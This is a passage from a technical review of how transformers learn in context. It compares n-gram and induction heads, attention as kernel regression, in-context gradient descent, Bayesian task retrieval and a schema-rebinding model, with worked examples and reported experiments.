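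The two explanations imply different behavior in this setup. A learner that extracts the underlying structure would work out the automaton's states and which symbols each one allows, while a learner that matches text would find where the last few symbols appeared earlier and look up what followed them.

Akyürek and colleagues found what they call an n-gram head (an n-gram is a run of n tokens) in layer 5 of a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attend to the previous token, so together they give every position a record of the two tokens before it. The layer 5 head then attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current two tokens. It did not favor tokens that the automaton had produced in the same state, which one would expect it to do if the model were inferring the automaton.

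The predictions of a larger, 12-layer transformer fit this account. On a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap), they were 0.21 away from a model that counts what followed the last two symbols, 0.31 from a standard algorithm that infers the automaton, and 0.36 from the true language. A small network that received only n-gram frequencies and learned how to combine them came closest, at 0.16. However, Akyürek and colleagues could decode from the transformers' activations whether two positions came from the same state, better than they could with other architectures. The models may have used this information in ways that the attention patterns don't show.

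A short sequence shows how such counts work, and how they can conflict:

```
x a p y a q y a q x a
```

The token "a" has been followed once by p and twice by q, so a model that matches one token gives q a probability of 67%. The sequence "x a" has been followed only by p, so a model that matches two tokens gives p a probability of 100%. The longer match is more specific but relies on a single example. Statisticians have long handled this trade-off by combining the two sets of counts.

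D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer induction circuit can do the mixing by itself. In its simplest form, their rule gives the next token $m$ the probability

$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s = m} e^{\beta o_s}}{\sum_s e^{\beta o_s}}$$

Here $s$ runs over the earlier positions that have two tokens before them, $x_s$ is the token at position $s$, and $o_s$ is how many of those two tokens match the current two, compared place by place. In the sequence above, p has an overlap of 2, both q's have an overlap of 1, and the six remaining positions have an overlap of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the totals are 7.4 for p, 5.4 for the two q's together and 6 for the rest.

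| Rule | p | q | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the last token | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Match the last two tokens | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Partial matches, β = 1 | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| Partial matches, β = 2 | 72% | 20% | 8% |

As $\beta$ grows, the rule approaches exact two-token matching. The formula is kernel regression with a kernel that counts shared tokens, whereas the January kiwi example counted shared kinds. So this sort of induction head already computes graded similarity, but only over surface tokens.

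D'Angelo and colleagues then trained small transformers, including standard ones, on random sequences over five tokens. When contexts that shared their most recent token tended to have similar continuations, the trained heads spread their attention over partial matches, as the formula predicts, and gave more weight to a match on the recent token than on the older one. A similar pattern seems to hold in Mistral-7B, where Oskin found 107 heads that responded strongly to a one-token match. In 101 of them, longer matches increased the response by at least half. Few of the model's heads are specialists, though. In the median head, the main operation accounted for only 23% of the attention that did not go to attention sinks.

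Akyürek and colleagues also built n-gram heads by hand and inserted them into RetNet and GLA, alternatives to the transformer that compress earlier text into a running summary. On the artificial languages, heads matching one, two and three tokens raised the share of valid predictions from 80% to 94% for RetNet and from 53% to 95% for GLA, compared with 93% for an ordinary transformer. In language models with 340 million weights trained on ordinary text, the added heads lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, in all three architectures. The transformer gained the most, 6.7%. This shows that n-gram matching is useful for real text. It also suggests that a transformer of that size doesn't learn to do it very well on its own, which counts slightly against the view that n-gram heads explain what transformers already do.

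### When the answer is not in the prompt

Suppose the demonstrations are "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing", and the test item is "Egypt:". Neither "Egypt" nor "Cairo" appears in the demonstrations, so a head that copies tokens can at best produce "Athens" or "Beijing". Tasks like this are called abstractive, as opposed to extractive tasks, whose answers the model can copy from the prompt. People often use few-shot prompts for abstractive tasks, so the objection is serious.

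Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether abstractive learning depends on copying. They trained a model with a billion weights but ignored its errors on every token it could have predicted by repeating an earlier pair of tokens, so training did little to reward copying. The ignored tokens made up 31.7% of the training text. After 5,000 training steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, against 93.7% for a normally trained model. A control model, trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random, reached 93.5%.

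On 34 abstractive tasks with five demonstrations each, the two models scored nearly the same at the end of training, with 19.5% for the copy-suppressed model and 20.6% for the normal one. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in a demonstration by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such cases, the copy-suppressed model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Copying apparently lowers accuracy when the answer isn't in the demonstrations.

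The copy-suppressed model also never went through the abrupt change, and its 500th-token score got worse during training while its few-shot ability developed. When Şahin and colleagues computed the score only on tokens that copying could not predict, the normal model showed no sudden jump either. The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues discovered therefore seems mainly to mark when models learn to copy. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) supports this conclusion. It reports that removing induction heads harms the score more than removing function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, while removing function-vector heads harms few-shot performance more.

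These models got only about a fifth of their answers right, and one strongly matching head remained after the treatment. Because the treatment suppressed only literal copying, fuzzy matching could still explain the results. Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter version that ignored tokens predictable from similar pairs as well, which excluded more than half of the text. After removing answers that were correct by chance, that model still beat the normal one on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly. But this version measured similarity between the tokens' input embeddings, which is cruder than the similarity a late layer could compute.

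In the Egypt problem, even perfect fuzzy matching can establish only that Egypt is like Greece and China. The head must then carry over the relation, capital of, rather than the answer, Athens. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, described heads that could help with this second step. When such a head attends to one member of a pair related by grammar or by the kind of fact stored in databases, it raises the probability of the other member. It could therefore get from Egypt to Cairo, but it would use a fact from in-weights learning, and another mechanism would have to use the demonstrations to select the relation.

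The best evidence that heads handle meaning comes from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), by Feucht, Todd and colleagues. They used activation patching to look for heads that copy whole words in four language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The word "waxwing", for example, consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head active just before the word raises the probability of "ax", not just of "w", it is probably carrying the word as a unit. The heads they found, called concept induction heads, attend to the last token of a word, where models tend to store its meaning. These heads overlap little with the heads that copy token by token.

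Removing the concept heads made Llama-2-7b worse at giving translations, synonyms and antonyms for a list of words in the prompt, but it could still copy nonsense. When the token heads were removed instead, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. Asked to copy text without their token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence and Llama-3-8b turned a loop in a Python program into an equivalent one-line expression. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, one of the four models, and weaker for single-token words.

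Feucht and colleagues then took the output of the concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and patched it into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". These heads therefore carry something close to a word's meaning, independent of any language.

This strongly supports the copying half of fuzzy matching, that B\* can be a meaning. It supports the matching half less strongly, because the test that identified the concept heads repeated the preceding tokens exactly, so the heads could find the right place by literal matching. Oskin's results suggest that matching by meaning also has limits. Models could find a passage from a description alone when it was close to the question, but at distances of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens their success fell from 95% to 16% or less, even in a model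 with 70 billion weights. Distant passages had to share a word with the question. Most few-shot prompts are far shorter than these distances, so the limit matters more for long documents than for a handful of demonstrations.

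## Prediction by averaging over similar examples

A head that matches by meaning can find an earlier passage that resembles the current one. The graded form of the similarity view lets all the demonstrations contribute to the answer, each in proportion to its resemblance to the test item. This is kernel regression, which Nadaraya and Watson introduced in 1964. When the answers are numbers, it averages them directly instead of counting votes, and each answer $y_i$ counts according to its demonstration's share $s_i$ of the total similarity:

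$$\hat{y} = \sum_i s_i\, y_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{K(x, x_i)}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}$$

Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (6, 1), the test item is 5, and the kernel $K$ is exp(−distance).

| Demonstration | Distance from 5 | Kernel value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0.018 | 4% |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 0.050 | 11% |
| (6, 1) | 1 | 0.368 | 84% |

Only the last demonstration has a nonzero answer, so the prediction equals its share of the total weight, about 0.84. The result depends on how steeply the kernel falls with distance. Doubling the distances in the exponent raises the prediction to 0.98, and halving them lowers it to 0.63. An infinitely steep kernel gives the answer of the nearest demonstration, and a flat one gives the plain average, 0.33.

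### Attention as a kernel

Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, described attention as a kernel smoother, and later papers, such as *Transformer with Fourier Integral Attentions* (2022) and *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (2026), derive the link explicitly. The derivation starts from the squared distance between a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k_j$:

$$\|q - k_j\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|k_j\|^2 - 2\, q \cdot k_j$$

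A Gaussian kernel is the exponential of minus this quantity, divided by some constant. With the constant $2\sqrt{d}$, it splits into two factors:

$$e^{-\|q-k_j\|^2/2\sqrt{d}} = e^{-(\|q\|^2+\|k_j\|^2)/2\sqrt{d}} \cdot e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}$$

The second factor is the exponentiated dot product in attention. If all keys have the same length, the first factor is the same for every $j$ and cancels when the softmax divides by the total. Attention is then exactly kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel, where the value vectors are the answers.

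Real keys differ in length. As *Elliptical Attention* (2024) notes, each attention score is still proportional to the Gaussian kernel, but the factor grows with the key's length, so a longer key gets more weight than a shorter one at the same distance from the query. Earlier layers could in principle correct for this. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proves that a softmax attention block can compute Gaussian kernel regression exactly if its inputs first go through a suitable nonlinear transformation.

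Similarity in Nosofsky's exemplar formula falls exponentially with distance, while a Gaussian kernel falls exponentially with the squared distance and so gives distant examples less weight. In the example above, the kernel exp(−distance²/2) would give the two distant demonstrations a combined 2% of the weight, compared with 16% before. Unlike Nosofsky's formula, attention also applies different matrices to the test item and the demonstrations, so its similarity need not be symmetric. Tversky's findings about North Korea and China are therefore less of a problem for attention than for a fixed psychological space.

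Nosofsky's model also assumes that people can shift their attention between dimensions from one task to the next. A frozen transformer's matrices are fixed, but it has many heads, each with its own measure of similarity, and different heads may influence the prediction for different prompts.

### Why an ideal predictor would average

Attention can compute kernel regression, but this doesn't explain why a model trained on ordinary text should use it for few-shot tasks. To suggest a reason, Han and colleagues model the training text as the output of a hidden Markov model, which moves randomly between unobserved states and emits a token from each. Every task corresponds to its own starting state. They then consider a perfect Bayesian predictor that is given this hidden Markov model and a few-shot prompt.

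The argument has two steps. As demonstrations accumulate, the predictor becomes nearly certain which task produced them. Once the task is settled, the probability of each answer to the test item is approximately a weighted vote among the demonstrations. The kernel in this vote is

$$K(x, x') = \mathrm{vec}(T_x)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathrm{vec}(T_{x'})$$

The matrix $T_x$ summarizes how the text $x$ should change the prediction of what comes next, vec lists the matrix's entries as one vector, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of those entries in the training text. Two inputs count as similar if they have similar implications for the text that follows.

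The proof assumes that the separator between demonstrations clearly marks a fresh start, and that the tasks produce sufficiently different text for the predictor to tell them apart. Even then, only part of the error vanishes as the number of demonstrations grows, so "converges" slightly overstates the result. The remaining error is larger for tasks whose text is less like the training text as a whole. The theorem is also about an ideal predictor, not a transformer. To connect the two, Han and colleagues point out that the direct Bayesian calculation needs more consecutive steps with each added demonstration, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Kernel regression needs just one attention layer once earlier layers have represented each input.

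The researchers looked for this kind of averaging in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, mostly using movie reviews that the model had to label as positive or negative. Attention from the last token concentrated on the demonstrations' labels and the ends of the prompt. For each of the model's 448 heads, the researchers used its attention to the demonstrations as kernel weights and calculated the weighted vote of their labels outside the model. The vote from the best head agreed with the model's own answer 89.2% of the time and with the correct answer 86.4% of the time. On five other datasets, the best head for each agreed with the model 63% to 84% of the time.

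These figures are less impressive than they look. Han and colleagues report that GPT-J was right on 89.6% of the reviews. On a two-way choice, a predictor with 86.4% accuracy and independent errors would already agree with GPT-J about 79% of the time. Picking the best of 448 heads also tends to raise the score, and nobody removed the head to test whether the model's answer depended on it.

A comparison with ordinary text similarity is more informative. When Han and colleagues took the kernel from two standard programs for measuring sentence similarity, kernel regression classified 50% and 52% of the reviews correctly, no better than guessing. With the best head's attention as the kernel, it classified 79% correctly. So if GPT-J averages over similar examples, it uses a specialized, learned measure of similarity rather than general resemblance between sentences. The heads whose attention gave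 predictions closest to the model's answers also tended to attend to demonstrations for which the model, given each text alone, predicted similar continuations. This is roughly what the kernel should measure according to the theory, although the correlations were not high.

The account explains why demonstrations that resemble the test item help more than others. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain two other facts. Changing the order of the demonstrations can change the answer, even though the order of terms doesn't affect a sum. Models also often do well when the demonstrations have random labels, but a vote among random labels should give a random answer.

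### Learning to copy the nearest neighbor

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that an attention layer can learn the steepest version of the rule for a simple case. Each prompt consists of random points on a sphere, each with a label of +1 or −1 that is unrelated to its position, followed by a new point. The target is the label of the point nearest to the new one. The model is a single softmax attention layer that outputs a weighted average of the labels.

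Points on a sphere all have the same length, so the nearest point is the one with the largest dot product. If training starts from a particular set of weights, the symmetry of the problem means that only two numbers change. One multiplies the dot products between the new point and the labeled ones, and the kernel gets steeper as it grows. The other keeps the new point from attending to itself, since it has no label. Li and colleagues showed that both numbers grow without limit under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error. Nearly all the attention therefore ends up on the nearest point, and the error goes to zero.

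The trained layer also behaves like a nearest-neighbor rule on other arrangements of points on the sphere, if the nearest point is closer by some margin than any point with a different label. In simulations with 16 to 64 labeled points, training from random starting weights also worked, but it was slower with more points and dimensions.

The theorem guarantees that training can find the rule when the rule is what the training rewards, but it doesn't establish whether predicting ordinary text rewards it. The layer also fails when the rule changes slightly. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that no one-layer transformer of this type can always give the right answer in a single pass when the target depends on the $K$ nearest points. This is probably because a softmax steep enough to exclude distant points also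 favors the nearest of the $K$ over the rest. The layer can learn the task if it is allowed to write out intermediate steps.

Large language models do better than copying the answer from the most similar example, at least with numbers. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 pairs of inputs and outputs from a random function, and asked for the output at a new input. The models' errors were well below those expected from a nearest-neighbor rule and generally close to those of Gaussian process regression, which is the best possible method when, as here, it is given the distribution that the functions were drawn from.

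Gaussian process regression also uses a kernel, but it isn't simple averaging:

$$\hat{y} = k_*^\top (\mathbf{K} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

The vector $k_*$ holds the similarities between the test item and the demonstrations, the matrix $\mathbf{K}$ holds the similarities among the demonstrations, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The inverse corrects for redundancy, so two nearly identical demonstrations don't count twice. It can also make some weights negative. Matching this method's accuracy suggests that the models use more of the information in the prompt than each demonstration's similarity to the test item, but it doesn't prove that they use this method.

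### Matching in language models

Experiments that interfere with a model's internal connections give more direct evidence. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato et al., 2024) studies Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights on six sentence-classification datasets, and describes a circuit with three steps. The model first summarizes each sentence at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". Attention heads then copy this summary to the label token, which now carries both the sentence's content and its label. Finally, heads at the last colon of the prompt attend to label tokens whose summaries resemble the test item's, and copy the labels. This is the induction circuit of the previous section, with sentence summaries in place of single tokens.

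Similarity between the full summaries predicted the correct label poorly. Useful matches appeared only in some heads, whose matrices pick out the relevant features. More than half of the heads that attended to the labels did not favor the correct one. The useful heads partly overlapped between datasets, as one would expect if the model shifted its attention between dimensions the way Nosofsky's participants did.

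Cho and colleagues then cut the connections for each step in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, which was 68.6% accurate with four demonstrations. As a control, they cut equal numbers of other connections at random.

| Connection cut in all layers | Change in accuracy (points) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Test item to its colon | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Demonstration's colon to its label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
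| Labels to the last colon | −10.2 | −0.1 |

Each step matters, but the third row is weak support for a circuit that Cho and colleagues call dominant. Removing the demonstrations altogether lowered performance by 17.9 points. If the path from the labels were the only route, cutting it should have caused about the same drop, but the drop was 10.2 points. They conclude that other routes run in parallel, including one between colons that lets the last colon pick up answers the model has already worked out at earlier ones.

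They also object that the kernel regression account ignores position. In their models, texts close together in the prompt had more similar summaries, so the last demonstrations had more influence. A defender can answer that position is one more feature in the kernel. This would explain the order effect that puzzled Han and colleagues, but the kernel would then measure something other than the similarity of the inputs.

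*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces a similar circuit in more detail in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The prompts paired sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into its label token. In later layers, about ninety heads compare the class of the test sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels whose classes match.

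To test what the heads compare, Gao and Gao replaced the sentence in one demonstration and kept its label. In prompts with six demonstrations, substituting a sentence of the opposite class changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 18, though the effect was much smaller in the Llama model. Substituting a different sentence of the same class changed the odds by only about 8%. The models evidently retrieved by class, and other resemblances between sentences made almost no difference. This is a rather coarse kind of similarity, since exemplar theories count resemblance on all features, and it is close to matching sentences by the role they fill.

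Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads obey the softmax formula with fixed similarities. Suppose that $n$ of the $N$ demonstrations match the test item's class. A matching label has the score $L$, other labels have the score 0, and everything else in the prompt contributes a constant $r$. The share of attention on the matching labels should then be

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r}$$

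With constants fitted separately for each head, the formula worked well for prompts with twelve demonstrations, where 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B stayed within 0.1 of the prediction. The same constants also worked fairly well for prompts with one demonstration per class. They failed for eighteen demonstrations, where the formula overestimated the attention for more than 90% of heads. Each head's total attention to matching labels seems to be nearly fixed, so additional demonstrations only divide it further. A kernel whose values depended only on the two inputs would not behave this way.

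Two other parts of the circuit have no counterpart in kernel regression. The first is a set of early heads that detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the later heads mostly attend to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class and 96% of the time with six, whereas a weighted average would already favor the right label after one. The second is a set of about two dozen heads that counteract the model's tendency to favor whichever label came last. Averaging by similarity is therefore at most the core of the mechanism, and other heads control when and how strongly it acts.

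### The gradient-descent account

A rival explanation holds that a transformer fits a model to the demonstrations as it reads them. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how attention could do this without changing any of the transformer's own weights. Take a linear model that predicts $w \cdot x$, start at $w = 0$, and measure its error on $N$ demonstrations by

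$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

One step of gradient descent moves $w$ against the slope of this error. With a step size of $\eta$, the slope at zero gives

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\, x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = w_1 \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The prediction is a sum of the known answers, each weighted by the dot product of its demonstration with the test item. Attention without the softmax computes the same sum if the keys are the $x_i$, the values are the $y_i$ and the query vector is $x$. The first step is therefore also a similarity-based prediction, as von Oswald and colleagues point out. Unlike in kernel regression, the weights needn't be positive or sum to 1.

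The second step is different. It replaces each answer by its residual, $y_i - w_1 \cdot x_i$, which is the part that the first step failed to predict:

$$w_2 = w_1 + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - w_1 \cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

Since $w_1$ depends on all the demonstrations, each residual does too. If the other demonstrations already account for a demonstration's answer, its residual is small and it adds little, however close it is to the test item. The result is still a weighted sum of the original answers, but a demonstration's weight no longer depends only on its own similarity to the test item. With enough steps, the method approaches Gaussian process regression without noise. In a transformer, each attention layer would carry out one step.

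Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on random linear problems. After a correction for scale, the weights of a one-layer model without softmax matched those they had constructed by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that, for linear regression data, the best layer of this type carries out exactly one step of gradient descent. The deeper models that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than plain gradient descent. They behaved like a variant that also uses the demonstrations in the prompt to transform the inputs at each step, which changes the similarities from layer to layer.

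This is strong evidence about small models trained only on regression, but much weaker evidence about language models. A single softmax head could not match gradient descent, although two heads came closer. Han and colleagues object that the inputs in such experiments are single vectors rather than sentences, and that the models are trained on the same kind of prompts used to test them. For nonlinear problems, the gradient descent account also needs earlier layers to represent the inputs suitably, as kernel regression does. The two accounts agree about a single layer, but disagree about whether later layers keep comparing the test item with examples whose answers are known or correct a prediction layer by layer.

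### What averaging cannot do

Suppose the demonstrations follow the rule $y = 2x$ at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, so the answers are 2, 4 and 6, and the test input is 10. Someone who notices the doubling will answer 20. Kernel regression with the kernel exp(−distance) predicts 5.15. No positive kernel can predict more than 6, because an average with positive weights always lies between the smallest and largest known answers. Gradient descent can exceed 6, and with $\eta/N = 0.05$ it predicts 14 after one step, 18.2 after two and 19.5 after three.

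The same limit keeps a vote from producing "Cairo" in the prompt about capitals, but it applies only to the output of attention. Later layers can transform the average into something new, so a failure of pure averaging doesn't rule out a mechanism that averages first and then transforms the result.

The opposite worry is that the view may exclude too little. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that the dot products in attention can learn any kernel from a very broad class, including asymmetric ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) observes that the exponential kernel of standard attention is one option among many, each with its own notion of similarity. With that much freedom, one could express almost any classification rule as similarity. For the January kiwi prompt, the kernel could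 be 1 when two lines have the same combination of kinds and 0 otherwise. The average would then return the right digit, but, as in Goodman's complaint about similarity, the kernel would already contain the rule it was supposed to replace.

The charge is fair against the claim that models use some kernel, but it has less force when researchers fix the kernel before they look at the answers. Han and colleagues partly did so when they compared attention with the continuations that the model predicted for each text alone. Gao and Gao also did so by fitting their constants on some prompts and testing them on others, and the failure at eighteen demonstrations shows that the claim is falsifiable. They also found that the models failed to use some features, such as the third letter of a word, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. This fits a kernel limited to features that earlier layers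 make available, since an unrestricted kernel could use the third letter as easily as any other feature.

Prompts like the one about capitals are a harder case because no demonstration shares the test item's answer. *Beyond the Induction Circuit* (Cho and Inoue, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for people's occupations and ends with Geoffrey Hinton, when "researcher" is not in any of the demonstrations. The demonstrations can only establish that the prompt asks for occupations rather than, say, nationalities.

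Cho and Inoue trained small transformers on artificial inputs with 16 attributes, each taking one of 16 values. Four demonstrations indicated which attribute to report. By chance, the right label was missing from the demonstrations in about 77% of such prompts. Even a model with one layer and one head did better than guessing, and extra demonstrations helped it little, probably because one was nearly enough to identify the attribute. A model with two layers and eight heads did much better, after improving suddenly during training. Before the improvement, its last position attended mainly to the demonstrations' inputs. Afterward, it attended mainly to a label, even when that label was not the answer.

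When Cho and Inoue replaced the attribute values with ones that had not occurred in training, the one-layer model's accuracy fell almost to chance. It could use the prompt to select an attribute it had already learned, but it could not learn a new one from the demonstrations.

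## Schemas as templates whose slots the prompt fills

Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that in-context learning in general works by picking out something the model already knows, as it does in Cho and Inoue's one-layer model. Swaminathan and colleagues accept this as one part of the explanation. In their version of the schema view, the model must also attach the prompt's new tokens to the roles in the pattern it has picked out.

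### Recognizing a task from training

In an example from Xie and colleagues, the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". The model was trained on many biographies that give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word of a biography, it has to infer what kind of text it is processing. The same inference lets it recognize the pattern in the prompt and answer "Polish".

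They call the kind of text a concept, and represent each concept as a hidden Markov model with its own transition probabilities. If a language model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, it predicts the answer $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\; d\theta$$

The first factor is the prediction under concept $\theta$, and the second is the probability of that concept given the prompt. As demonstrations accumulate, this probability concentrates on one concept, and that concept's prediction becomes the model's prediction.

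Prompts, however, don't look like training text. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps could count as evidence for the wrong concept. The main theorem is that the error falls to the lowest possible level if the evidence within each demonstration outweighs the misleading evidence from the jumps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right concept starts at odds of 1 to 9, each demonstration multiplies the odds by 6, and each jump divides them by at most 2. The odds are then at least even after two demonstrations and at least 9 to 1 after four. If a jump could divide them by 8, the theorem would give no guarantee. Longer demonstrations help because they add evidence without adding jumps.

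To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, an artificial dataset of about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. They trained transformers on it, as well as LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time and here had no attention. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens each, transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers got 60%, 81% and 85% of the answers right, and an LSTM got 96%. Because the LSTM did best without attention, GINC is poor evidence about attention in particular. In-context learning failed when the training text came from only one concept, and when the prompts came from five concepts that were not in the training text. The second failure is expected if the models could only retrieve concepts they had learned in training.

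The proof makes the strong assumptions that the prompt's concept is among the training concepts and that, under that concept, any hidden state can follow any other. The Gradient's review article *In-Context Learning, In Context* reports further objections. Ferenc Huszár thinks that the analysis assumes too much about how the task relates to the training distribution, and that the task studied is closer to completing a sequence than to classification. Gabriel Poesia points out that a real transformer that makes as few errors as the ideal Bayesian predictor need not work the same way.

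Experiments on language models give mixed evidence for retrieval. As The Gradient recounts, Min and colleagues found that demonstrations with random labels helped almost as much as correct ones. This fits retrieval, since the inputs, the format and the set of possible labels can identify a familiar task even when the pairings are wrong. But Wei and colleagues found that large models given consistently flipped labels, such as "negative" for positive reviews, learned to flip their answers. Retrieval alone could explain this only if the models had already learned a concept for reversed labels in training.

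Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, compared small transformers with an exact Bayesian predictor on numerical prompts. Each prompt gave examples of a function from one of two linear families, and the transformer had to infer both the family and the function. At every prompt length, its errors and the weights implied by its answers almost exactly matched the Bayesian predictor's. When the training tasks were varied enough, however, transformers also generalized to kinds of functions missing from training, and on these they departed from the Bayesian predictor. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate the martingale property, which requires a learner's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after more data. A Bayesian learner must have this property when the order of the data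 doesn't matter.

### A graph with several states per token

The model that Swaminathan and colleagues use is called a clone-structured causal graph. It is a hidden Markov model in which each hidden state always emits the same token, but several states, called clones, can emit the same one. Such graphs were originally a tool for navigation, where two spots in a room may look identical and only the route to them tells them apart. Applied to text, the model gives a sequence of tokens the probability

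$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \sum_{z_1,\dots,z_N} P(z_1)\,P(x_1 \mid z_1)\prod_{n=2}^{N} P(z_n \mid z_{n-1})\,P(x_n \mid z_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the token at position $n$ and $z_n$ is the hidden state that emits it. The transition probabilities $P(z_n \mid z_{n-1})$ form a graph, with states as nodes and possible steps as arrows. The emission table $P(x_n \mid z_n)$ lists which token each state emits.

Clones let the model separate different uses of a word. "Bank" in "bank robber" and "bank" in "river bank" can have separate clones, each with its own likely continuations. Different contexts can also share a clone. If "bread and butter" and "milk and honey" pass through the same clone of "and", the model gives some probability to "bread and honey", even if that phrase never occurred in training.

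In this account, the transition graph is the schema, and all the clones of one token form a slot. Every state in a slot must emit the same token. The model can therefore keep the graph and the slots and change only the emission table, just as someone who knows a room's layout can still find their way after the walls are repainted. Swaminathan and colleagues call this change rebinding.

### Rebinding, step by step

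Suppose a model has learned to reverse a list from the sequence "[ A B C D E ] [ E D C B A ]". Its graph is a chain of 14 states, with two clones for each letter, one in the input list and one in the output. The model is then given the prompt "[ K M N P R ] [", with letters it has never seen in this role.

1. It gives every token a small probability in every state, so that unfamiliar tokens don't make the prompt impossible.
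2. For each position, it calculates how probable every token would be, given all the other tokens in the prompt. The brackets fit the reversal graph, which predicts A at the second position, where the prompt has K.
3. Wherever the actual token had a predicted probability above a set threshold, the state behind it becomes an anchor and keeps its token. Here the anchors are the brackets.
4. Wherever the model predicted some other token above the threshold, it marks the state behind that wrong prediction for rebinding, unless the state is an anchor.
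5. It freezes the transition graph and re-estimates the emission table for the marked states only.

The slot for A now emits K, the slot for B emits M, and so on. Because both clones of A belong to the same slot, the state at the end of the output list also emits K, even though the prompt contains K only in the input. The model then follows the most likely path through the graph and produces "R P N M K ]". Anchors and unrelated slots keep their old tokens, so the new letters don't overwrite what the model learned about brackets or other tasks.

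The same procedure can handle a new word. In the sentence "I wrote in a notebook using a dax", the graph predicts a word like "pencil" or "pen" at the end. Rebinding attaches "dax" to the corresponding clone, and the model can then use the word wherever that clone occurs.

When several schemas fit the brackets equally well, the algorithm rebinds all of them and compares the results. In a simplified example, the demonstration is "[ K M N ] [ N M K ]" and three schemas were learned with the letters A, B and C. One reverses the list, one moves each element forward one place (the last goes to the front), and one moves each element back one place. The table lists the tokens each slot would have to emit in the input and in the output.

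| Slot | Reversal | Forward shift | Backward shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K, K | K, M | K, K |
| B | M, M | M, K | M, N |
| C | N, N | N, N | N, M |

Under reversal, each slot takes only one token, while under either shift, two slots take two tokens each, so the re-estimated table gives each of those tokens a probability of one half. Reversal then gives the six letters a combined probability of 1, compared with 1/16 for each shift, so the next pass selects reversal. The procedure is a form of expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and re-estimating the table. In the examples that Swaminathan and colleagues show, one round was enough.

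### Three experiments

The first experiment used GINC and tested retrieval without rebinding. The trained graph separated into five clusters of states, one for each concept. With 50 clones per token, it was more than 95% accurate on contexts of 8 and 10 tokens, but with 10 clones it was less than 75% accurate. Like the networks that Xie and colleagues trained, the graph failed on concepts missing from training.

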